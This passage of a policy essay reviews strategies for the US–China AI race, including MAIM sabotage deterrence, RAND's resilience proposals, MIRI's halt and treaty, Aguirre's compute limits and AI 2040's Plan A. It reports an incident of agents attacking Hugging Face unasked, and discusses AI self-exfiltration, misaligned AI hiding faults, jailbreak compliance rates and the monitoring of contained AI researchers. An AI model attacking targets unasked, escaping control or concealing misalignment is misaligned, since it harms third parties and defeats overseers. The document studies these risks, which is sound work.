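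America can't enforce the chip controls alone, because the most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply other essential parts of the chain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends stronger enforcement together with allies. It also wants America to be other countries' preferred AI partner, so that fewer of them try to build their own frontier computing power. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, emphasises innovation and worldwide adoption of American AI more, and is sceptical of heavy-handed attempts to slow China. Enforcing the controls and spreading American AI can conflict, because each data centre abroad that America helps to fill with its chips is another place where a Chinese company might rent them.

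### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner values a lead because it would give a developer time for safety work. In the middle of an intelligence explosion, a developer might need to stop for six months to check that its systems are safe, or move much of its compute to alignment research. A two-year lead would allow this, but a two-month lead would leave no margin. America would then use its position to enforce safety rules on everyone else. His model is nuclear nonproliferation, in which other countries accepted limits in exchange for help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and American military power backed the bargain. He considers a safety treaty between equals fanciful because, in a close race, either side could break it and reach superintelligence first, and each would fear that the other was about to.

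Anthropic hopes for something more modest and says the competition has no finish line. In its good scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and democracies use that time to set the rules. The lead also gives democracies leverage in safety talks with China and puts American companies under less pressure to skip tests before a release.

Anthropic supports this with figures on Chinese safety practices. In 2025, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results. US government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good reasons to worry about criminals using Chinese models, but weaker evidence that a Chinese developer would be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence,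 because a model that complies with malicious requests is still doing what people tell it to do.

According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. He also thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If Chhabra's estimate of six to nine months is right, the present lead is too short to allow even one extra year unless China slows down too, but a lead of 18 months could allow it. So it is consistent to want both slower AI development at home and tighter export controls to extend the lead.

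But somebody has to decide to use the lead for safety. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the president turns down a pause because America is winning. A government that believes superintelligence brings military dominance also has a reason to want it sooner. And a lead long enough to allow time for safety work may frighten the country that is behind. Bauschard warns that it could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a report in which FP Analytics said that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were nearing AGI.

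### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a superpower would sabotage its rival's AI rather than accept permanent inferiority, and that this could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Suppose America is close to building superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, China may perish along with everyone else. If it keeps control, China faces a rival with overwhelming weapons. China's survival is at stake either way, so it will try to disable the project first. America would do the same if China were ahead. Since each side knows this, neither makes an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War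 situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. They believe MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. Next it can sabotage them covertly, for example by getting an insider to tamper with the training data, or by hacking a training run so that it produces a disappointing model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is a precedent for this. If covert sabotage fails, the state can openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step is to bomb the data centre, though Hendrycks and colleagues think it would probably be unnecessary. In the worst case, the state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

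They want governments to take several steps to keep this stable. Each side should explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that the other doesn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Both should improve their cyberweapons, because a state that can stop a project by hacking has less need to bomb it. Companies should build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Governments also need some way to tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre running chatbots. And they have to keep large stocks of AI chips away from rogue states and terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage may not deter.

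This last condition leads Hendrycks and colleagues to support strict export controls, and they also want America to stay competitive, so in practice their strategy overlaps with the case for leading. But they reject an attempt at monopoly. Some people have proposed an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that China would notice such a project, and that its supporters simply assume China would tolerate the result.

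### Whether the threat would keep the peace

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr doubts that governments could observe a rival's progress well enough to justify starting a war over it. He also sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a single misreading could trigger an attack.

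*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests some ways for governments to observe each other's AI projects. Security at most AI companies is poor, so a spy might need only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service. The threat of sabotage also gives each government leverage to demand inspections, so governments would rely less on spies. Eventually AI systems might do the inspections, reading a company's code on site and reporting only whether it was building something forbidden, without revealing its secrets.

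The first answer relies on weak security, which almost everybody wants to fix, including Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to stop terrorists from stealing models. As security improves, spying gets harder. The answer about inspections seems better, but a country that accepts inspectors in its data centres has already agreed to a kind of arms control. MAIM may be a way to get such an agreement, in which case it can't fully replace one.

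*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly seeks to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research in a loop. It would leave ordinary commercial AI alone. This was a reasonable place to draw a line in March 2025. By September 2026, though, Amodei was writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", including at his own company. AI had taken over research work gradually, so it would be hard to say when anyone crossed the line. If any government responded with sabotage, it did not say so publicly.

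Sabotage deters a rival only if the rival knows who did it, and revealing that risks retaliation. This is a problem for one possible defense of MAIM. A defender could say that a vague threshold matters less when the first attacks are mild, because a government that is 30% sure its rival has gone too far might spoil a training run but wouldn't start a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts it as an advantage that training runs often go wrong by themselves, since this gives the attacker cover. But a company that blames its own software will fix the software and try again.

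A government could also mistake an attack that nobody ordered for a deliberate one. Amodei's essay describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. If agents like these attacked a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government might well take it for the first rung of the escalation ladder.

Mazarr also finds the threat of physical attack hard to believe, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that cyberattacks would usually be enough. Whether they would be depends on how dispersed and well protected AI projects become. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent the attack, so a rival would have to act early, when its evidence was weakest.

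His deepest objection is to the analogy with nuclear weapons. The Cold War did not become a nuclear war because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. Each knew that enough of the other's weapons would survive to retaliate, so it could safely wait in a crisis. MAIM depends on the ability to strike first, which makes waiting dangerous, at least for a government that expects it will no longer be able to stop its rival in a few months.

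### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND want America to be able to wait. They trace much of the danger to the belief that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy aims to get through the transition without a strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, and to leave future leaders with as many options as possible. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

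A RAND podcast (2026) compares the AI race to shooting rapids rather than rowing in a regatta. On this view, governments have only limited influence over how fast AI advances and can't see far ahead, so much of the skill lies in staying upright.

The word "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where it meant being able to absorb an attack without having to respond at once. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack would destroy its weapons on the ground. By the late 1960s their arsenals were much more likely to survive, so leaders could take their time in a crisis. Frelinger, who began his career as a nuclear analyst, says a decision no longer had to be "completely life-or-death".

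Applied to AI, the strategy has two main parts. America would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less and China would have less reason to try one. It would also develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. America would then be able to deal with a Chinese breakthrough without attacking preemptively.

Mazarr has a similar proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. America and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. America would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would disperse and harden data centres, strengthen cybersecurity, and learn to run essential services while some systems are down. Many of these precautions would also help against terrorists and runaway AI, which he considers a more likely source of harm than a sudden bid for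 world domination.

Resilience and MAIM partly work against each other. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage, which requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, while the RAND proposals would make them harder to damage. If superintelligence could bring dominance within months, hardened data centres would protect the side seeking it and leave its rival few options short of war. If the advantage arrives slowly and unevenly, no single moment would justify an attack, and resilience makes more sense.

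Mazarr expects superintelligence to come gradually, through many small steps, and in some fields long before others. He thinks many of its benefits will take years to arrive because people will still have to test discoveries and build factories. He concedes that what leaders believe matters at least as much as whether he is right. He is confident that they will notice the gradual pace, but this seems a bit less likely now that Amodei says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026.

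In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make the rivalry more stable. A shorter transition would at least reduce the time each side spends guessing what the other has. But it would also leave less time to build the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller are counting on.

### Root's games

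In the game in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, America and China choose between speed and restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also lets them sabotage each other, then adds complications one at a time. The numbers below are invented to show how each game can work and are not Root's.

In the first game, each country chooses once between cooperation and sabotage:

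| America's choice | If China cooperates | If China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 10 for each country | 1 for America, 12 for China |
| Sabotage | 12 for America, 1 for China | 4 for each country |

Both countries grow faster if they cooperate than if they sabotage each other, but this is another prisoner's dilemma. A country's payoff from sabotage is 2 higher than from cooperation if its rival cooperates, and 3 higher if its rival sabotages, so both choose sabotage and each gets a payoff of 4.

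Root's first game differs from the peaceful stand-off of MAIM because holding back doesn't make a country any safer. Under MAIM, countries use sabotage in response to a bid for dominance, so a country that holds back can expect its rival to leave it alone. For MAIM to work, each country has to make its attacks depend on the other's behaviour, and the other has to know this.

Root next adds "wonder weapons", new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Suppose they add 5 to the payoff of a country that sabotages a cooperative rival and take 5 from the rival's. The gain from sabotaging a cooperative rival then rises from 2 to 7, and the loss from failing to sabotage a hostile one rises from 3 to 8.

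The third game is repeated. Repetition often helps people cooperate, because they can punish a cheat in the next round. With the payoffs in the table, two countries that would respond to one act of sabotage by sabotaging in every later round can keep cooperating if there is always at least a 25% chance of another round. But Root finds that repetition makes competition worse in the AGI race. One possible reason is that an early success can last. Suppose a country that sabotages a cooperative rival has a 50% chance of gaining a permanent lead, worth 12 in every later round. Cooperation then requires at least a 50% chance of another round. If a permanent lead is at least 75% likely, cooperation fails no matter how long the countries expect to keep playing, because a defeated rival can't punish the country that sabotaged it.

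Root then allows pre-emptive strikes. Suppose waiting is worth 4 to a country if its rival also waits and −10 if the rival strikes, while striking is worth 2 if the rival waits and −4 if both strike. Neither country wants to attack a peaceful rival, but a country that thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to strike does better by striking first. Each may know that the other is making the same calculation, which raises its estimate of the chance of an attack. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would help by making a surprise attack less damaging. If being attacked while waiting were worth −5 instead of −10, a country would wait unless it thought an attack more than two-thirds likely.

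The last extension adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous models to other states or groups. Root finds that these could make cooperation on nonproliferation possible. To add these risks to the table, we can subtract D from both countries' payoffs for each country that chooses sabotage. If D is below 2, both still choose sabotage. Between 2 and 3, each cooperates if it trusts the other to. Above 3, cooperation is better whatever the other does. Because the risks accumulate, D might rise from 1 to 4 over some years.

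This works only if the rivalry causes the danger. If misaligned AI were equally likely whether or not the countries cooperated, it would lower every number in the table by the same amount and wouldn't change their choice. The countries also act on what they believe D to be. The attack on Hugging Face helped convince Amodei that AI companies should slow down, while Trump still argued that America had to keep its lead.

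## Stopping before superintelligence and building tools instead

If racing is dangerous enough, a country does better by stopping, whatever its rival does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began with technical alignment research and turned mostly to policy and public communication in 2023, thinks racing to superintelligence is that dangerous. Its policy team thinks that misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that nobody is on course to learn how to align it in time, so it wants a worldwide halt. Other people who want to stop short of superintelligence have thought more about what to build instead.

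### MIRI's four scenarios

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher describe four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

- Off switch and halt: governments build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and later use them.
- US national project: the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide.
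- Light touch: private companies keep developing AI with little interference, much as they do now.
- Threat of sabotage: states keep AI weak by threatening to disrupt each other's projects, as under MAIM.

They rate the risks like this:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
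| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt rates at least as well as every alternative in each column, but the ratings assume the halt works. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving one separately, as a drawback. A halt that collapsed could be worse than a race, because the first superintelligence might then come from a secret project.

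Whether a halt is worth the risk of collapse depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing carries a 50% chance of catastrophe, a halt that holds carries 5%, and a halt that collapses carries 60%. The halt is then the better choice if its chance of holding is above about 18%. If the three risks are instead 10%, 1% and 20%, that chance must be above about 53%.

Barnett and Scher reject the national project because too much has to go right. America would have to keep its lead, keep powerful AI away from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome any limits on hardware or software, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its AI into a decisive advantage, and avoid being taken over by an authoritarian. If each of these had an independent 80% chance, the plan would succeed about 21% of the time. They aren't really independent, since a long lead would make several of them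 easier. But Barnett and Scher think the plan is extremely unlikely to produce an aligned superintelligence, and a longer lead wouldn't help much if alignment needs decades of work.

They expect the light-touch approach to end by itself, because governments won't leave private companies in charge of systems that could create new weapons of mass destruction. Until then, foreign spies would steal models that the companies can't protect, and some developers would publish models that terrorists could use.

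The threat of sabotage might slow AI development, but Barnett and Scher, like Mazarr, worry that rivals might not see enough of each other's projects to keep deterrence stable. If they did, they might end up with something close to an off switch, because they would already be monitoring each other closely.

### What an off switch is

The off switch is the equipment, laws and institutions that a legitimate authority would need to stop dangerous AI everywhere, possibly for decades. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. It would have to know where the chips are, check what people are doing with them, have the legal power to shut them down, and have a plan for anyone who refuses. The switch could have several settings, from shutting down one runaway system to banning all frontier training.

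Barnett and Scher separate building the ability to halt AI development from using it. They admit that too few people currently support a halt, so they mainly ask governments to keep the option open. People who don't share MIRI's pessimism could agree to that, because the same powers would help against terrorists.

Using the switch could involve three stages. The first might be an emergency that governments have to contain, such as an AI copying itself out of its developer's control. A pause of months or years would follow. A country with a long lead could begin this pause alone and use the time to negotiate, but if America's lead is short, China would have to stop too. The last stage is a moratorium lasting years or decades. To make a pause easier, Barnett and Scher suggest, among other things, studying how to concentrate AI development in the United States, including through tight export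 controls on chips. People who want America to win the AI race also support such controls.

Much of the switch's design is unsettled, including who should control it and what evidence should trigger it. False alarms would be expensive, but a switch pressed too late would be useless. The idea also has no close precedent. Countries have agreed to ban biological weapons and to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but they gave up relatively little in the short term by doing so. With AI, governments would have to stop development while AI was still making them richer and stronger.

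### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn MIRI's proposal into a treaty. They offer it as a way to implement the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed in October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control.

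The United States and China would lead the treaty through an executive council and bring in as many other countries as they could. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty's limits are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and inspectors would monitor the training. Below 10²², anyone could train freely. The upper limit is about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep building specialised AI, such as self-driving cars.

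Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

But better algorithms would make a small cluster more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do in four weeks what now takes them two years. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

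The treaty would therefore ban research into better ways of training general AI. This ban is its most controversial part. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. People disagree about how well such a ban could be verified.

Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then sabotage the project as a last resort. Sabotage would have to work every time. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all got nuclear weapons despite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence would be too many. The low rating for war in MIRI's earlier table therefore looks optimistic, especially if a country that refuses to join has nuclear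 weapons.

A government that tracks chips and researchers could also abuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is fifty years away, people would have to live under surveillance for decades to prevent a distant danger.

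Some people think a short pause would be enough, since AI may soon be able to do alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues doubt this because early AGI may not be good enough to solve alignment, and AI that is good enough may be too dangerous to trust with it.

They also want to stop before anyone trains AI that can do much of AI research. Once such AI exists, limiting training wouldn't be enough, and governments would also have to control how people use existing models. If Amodei is right that AI has started to improve itself, a treaty that doesn't restrict existing models may already be too permissive.

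### Closing the gates

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, looks for a narrower target. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. GPT-4 was general, but it needed a person to direct it. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, but that is its only task. Aguirre thinks the most serious danger comes from AI with all three properties, because it could replace people altogether and might escape their control. He also thinks countries racing to build it are wrong about what they would gain, because superintelligence would take power away from whoever built it.

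He proposes limiting training compute to 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a thousand times MIRI's limit and more than any model had used by March 2025. He would also limit the speed at which an AI runs to 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take about 100,000 H100s. Companies would have to report any model that reached a hundredth of either limit. If a developer used a larger model to teach a smaller one, the smaller model's training total would include the compute used to train the larger one, so distillation wouldn't get around the limit.

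Chipmakers would help enforce this. They could build chips that connect only to approved chips, or that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence. Aguirre would start with America pausing larger training runs. It could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. An agreement with China and other chipmaking countries would come next, with an international agency to oversee it.

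If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, in a little over six years a model within MIRI's limit could do what takes 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's limit, today. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to prevent that. Aguirre proposes no such ban and accepts that his limit might have to be lowered or might eventually stop being useful.

He expects the limits to prevent superintelligence but not necessarily AGI, so he would use liability to discourage companies from building AGI. Developers of AI with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they hadn't been careless. Everyone involved in making the system would share responsibility, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A developer that showed its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable would instead face ordinary liability, which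 requires proof of fault.

Legislators could pass these liability rules quickly, but nobody can sue after an extinction. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent very large risks. In the longer term he wants a licensing system in which developers have to make a safety case, a documented argument that their AI is safe enough:

| Type of AI | Needed before training | Needed before release |
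|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | A safety case for some uses |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk is small |
| Above either compute limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

So he wouldn't quite forbid AGI. Companies could build it under the limits and release it if they could guarantee that people would stay in control. Since nobody can guarantee that yet, his rules would at first have nearly the same effect as a ban.

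### Tool AI and d/acc

Aguirre would still build a lot of powerful AI. In his version of Tool AI, people make the important decisions, and developers can estimate how likely the system is to exceed its limits and justify that estimate. He hopes developers will eventually prove mathematically that a person can always shut a system down. Such proofs currently work only for short programs and simple properties.

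Tools don't have to be large. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. Developers could also build a very capable system by combining several specialised models with ordinary software, and people could still follow how its parts worked together.

Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI. He thinks nearly everyone could still benefit later, though people who die in the meantime would not. Tools might also be better for workers. He cites work by the economist Anton Korinek and others in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of people's jobs, then collapse once it takes over too much.

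The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, published in August 2025, describes two possible futures up to 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios after interviewing researchers, technologists and other experts. In the Tool AI scenario, developers concentrate on controllable and often narrow systems that speed up scientific progress without replacing human judgement. This could work only if tools provided most of what people want from AGI and companies had a reason to stop there. Aguirre was one of the contributors, so the scenario's resemblance to his essay isn't independent support for it.

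The other scenario is about d/acc, which stands for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed defensive acceleration in a 2023 essay. The idea is to change the order of invention so that defences arrive before the dangers they protect against. Suppose AI that can help an amateur make a deadly virus arrives in 2029. The world may cope if cheap air filters and fast vaccine production arrive in 2027, but if they arrive in 2032, everyone is exposed for three years.

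In the d/acc scenario, progress comes from the bottom up. New ways of coordinating advance science, government and infrastructure, and people build systems that protect privacy and recover well from attacks. The Foresight Institute says d/acc has often remained abstract, partly because its supporters deliberately leave room for many approaches, so it wanted to show what d/acc might look like in practice. It also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about milestones in both futures, so people can check how plausible the scenarios are. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* offers the scenarios for criticism and doesn't claim that either will happen.

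The two scenarios partly conflict. Building only tools requires someone powerful enough to stop developers who want to build agents, while d/acc tries to spread power widely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) likewise notes that restricting access to AI reduces some risks, but that the danger of concentrated power is a reason to widen access. Aguirre considers the problem worst for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. He would rather share the benefits through public and nonprofit developers, a public fund that owns shares in AI companies, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, Erkers discussed the trade-offs of decentralisation and the possibility of combining the two scenarios.

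MIRI doesn't think defence will be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be much cheaper than any protection against them. Even if defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may have it first. Scher and colleagues expect AI to be able to break into critical computer systems before anyone has used AI to secure them. Superintelligence might also invent weapons that no one has thought to defend against. These are good reasons not to rely on d/acc alone, but building defences would still be useful during a halt or under Aguirre's limits.

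### Whether agents would beat tools

The biggest problem for Tool AI is that customers may prefer agents. If a worker who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each piece of a tool's work, each check costs $10. An agent that works unsupervised saves the $10 but makes more mistakes. If a mistake costs $1,000, the agent is cheaper as long as it makes extra mistakes in fewer than 1% of tasks. It is also faster, and the company can run a thousand copies without hiring anyone to check them. As agents become more reliable, a company that insists on checking everything will lose business in more and more fields.

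MIRI expects competition to lead companies to deploy AI that pursues long-term goals with little human oversight, a prediction Barnett and Scher made in May 2025.

Aguirre's liability rules would make agents less attractive. Suppose each mistake also does $9,000 of damage to other people, and the company has to pay for it. The agent is then cheaper only if it makes extra mistakes in fewer than 0.1% of tasks. But if agents keep improving, liability only delays the switch to them. It also does little about rare disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Aguirre would rely on licences and compute limits for those.

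He could also answer that many of AI's benefits don't require agents. This is fairly convincing for science, where researchers want to examine the results anyway, but less so for work like customer service, where companies save money by not having a person involved.

It may be hard to keep a tool from becoming an agent, because someone can ask a capable model what to do next, have a simple program carry out the answer, and then ask again. Aguirre admits that a very general and capable system may be difficult to keep passive, and he suggests training models that are bad at planning or that avoid questions about what to do. His liability rules would count a system as passive only if it stayed passive after small modifications. That is the right test, but the most capable general models might all fail it.

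He also says large majorities of the public want slower and more careful AI development. People can want this and still buy agents, because each buyer gets the benefit of using one while the danger is spread over everyone, much as in the race between companies. A law might therefore be popular even if customers keep buying what it would restrict.

So far, events have mostly supported the objection. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that AI's autonomy lagged behind its other abilities, though companies were already calling 2025 the "year of the agent". By July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed the growing deployment and capabilities of autonomous agents among the past year's key developments in AI risk. AI companies were by then also using coding agents in their own engineering.

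The spread of agents suggests that many companies want them under present laws. It doesn't prove that agents do better work than people with tools, because some companies may only be experimenting. It is also weak evidence of what companies would choose if they had to pay for all the harm their agents caused.

But it does make Aguirre's plan harder to carry out. By his definitions, a general model with expert-level skills counts as AGI once it can do long tasks with little supervision, and some coding agents probably qualify. He warned that AI is extremely difficult to withdraw once people use it. In early 2025, his rules would mostly have stopped companies from building new products. Now governments might have to take away products that companies already depend on, or accept weaker guarantees.

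The objection matters less for MIRI, because its treaty limits the training of general AI whether or not the AI is an agent. Still, the more useful agents become, the more a country could gain by breaking the treaty. d/acc allows agents, and defenders could use them to find and fix security flaws, but it requires that defenders get good agents before attackers do.

### When a ban would end

MIRI and Aguirre both propose bans that could eventually be lifted. MIRI might support lifting the halt once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems, experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. A project under global monitoring could then proceed carefully. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or concentration of power.

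The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its proposed ban only with public support as well as scientific agreement, so the public could keep the ban even if scientists thought superintelligence was safe. Aguirre also wants a global discussion before anyone goes further. He accepts that people might eventually choose to build controllable AGI, or even to let machines run the world.

In practice, though, these bans might last forever. During a halt, researchers could test their methods only on AI weaker than superintelligence, and MIRI thinks the hardest problems will probably appear only in more capable systems. So someone could always object that the evidence wasn't good enough. Aguirre describes the kind of superhuman AI companies are trying to build as inherently uncontrollable. If he's right, nobody could make a successful safety case for it, and his ban would last until someone invented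 a different kind of AI.

A ban could also end too early. Scher and colleagues worry that leaders might come to fear a secret project so much that they abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

With d/acc there is no ban to lift, and people can keep developing AI while they work on defences. But they have to keep those defences ahead of new dangers for as long as new dangers keep appearing. If a dangerous enough weapon arrives before the defence against it, they may not get another chance to build one.

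## Slowing down together under an agreement

Governments could agree to slow AI development enough for safety research to keep up, rather than ban superintelligence. The most detailed proposal of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026. Like the group's earlier *AI 2027*, it tells a year-by-year story, this time about a deal between the United States and China called Plan A.

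Plan A is a recommendation that the group doesn't expect governments to adopt, though it tries to predict what would follow if they did. The group wrote it as a story because it thinks most AI policies turn out not to work once someone tries to write a plausible, detailed account of how they succeed. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their interests and cheat when it benefits them. The story therefore assumes that an American president would propose the deal, and tests whether it would then work.

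### From the deal to superintelligence

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the scenario chapter by chapter. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest election issue, and the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. In 2029 the president declares that the race must end and proposes cooperation. China accepts because it too fears unemployment, unrest and rogue AI, and because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

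The deal's first-year measures are crude. Both countries declare their large chip purchases, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training, though companies can keep running their existing models. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined what the story calls the Consortium. Development restarts in 2030, the year AI would have fully automated AI research if nobody had intervened.

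Progress under the agreement is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. In 2032 the economy grows by about 50%, and AI and robots do about 20% of all work, measured by value. By 2035 they do about 85%. By then AI is at least as good as the top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making it more capable. People and AI systems spend the next five years working on alignment. In 2040 regulators begin to loosen the limits, institutions hand over so much to AI that humans could no longer shut it all down, and a careful build-up to superintelligence begins.

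### What each part of the deal is for

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo names five problems that superintelligence creates. From least to most worrying, they are misuse by terrorists and other weak actors, the loss of nearly all jobs, a world war, concentration of power, and loss of control. Plan A has four principles for dealing with them.

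The first is to gain time, mainly to prevent loss of control. Kokotajlo thinks developers can't rely on fixing faults as they appear, because an AI that knows it is misaligned may hide this until it no longer needs to. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and start again with a different design. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves, so the pause comes at expert-level AI, when perhaps a billion AI researchers could be thinking at 100 times human speed.

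Those AI researchers might be misaligned, so the Consortium keeps them in data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything they do, and testers constantly try to break the defences. Alexander says none of this would contain a superintelligence, so nobody builds one yet. Researchers first use these AIs to develop more trustworthy ones, which then work on the rest of the problem.

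The second principle is total research transparency. Companies publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centres, while customers' conversations stay private. Rivals can then notice dangerous practices, and outsiders can check what values a company is training into its AI. Under Plan A, anybody with the skill to read the research could discover a secret loyalty, whereas only a few insiders could have done so in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

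Diffusion, the third principle, means letting dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no chief executive or president controls the only army of AI systems. Kokotajlo says this follows from the first two principles, because others catch up if progress is slow and the methods are public.

But slow, public progress with many competitors would be a terrible starting point for a new race. In the Armstrong model with public information, how safely the leader develops AI depends on the size of its lead, and Plan A deliberately removes that lead. The companies would also have far more compute than before. In the scenario, 0.001% of the world's compute early in the deal is about 2,800 H100s' worth, which implies a world total of about 280 million. By 2034 the total is 60 billion, over 200 times as much.

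The fourth principle, reversibility, is meant to deal with this. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where each country's data centres are within reach of the other's military. If the deal collapses, America and Canada move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys the chips to keep them out of American hands. The reverse happens in Mongolia. Each country might also hold a switch that disables the other's chips. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but the two countries agree in advance on what each will lose, and neither has to bomb the other's homeland.

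Destroying chips doesn't erase what developers know about building AI. MIRI's treaty relies on an estimate that algorithms get three times as efficient each year. If that continued for five years, each surviving chip could do as much as 243 chips could in 2029, which would cancel out the destruction. The Consortium therefore steers progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms. Even so, if the agreement collapsed, no one would regain their lead and companies would still know how to build expert-level AI, so the new race would probably start closer to superintelligence than the old one did.

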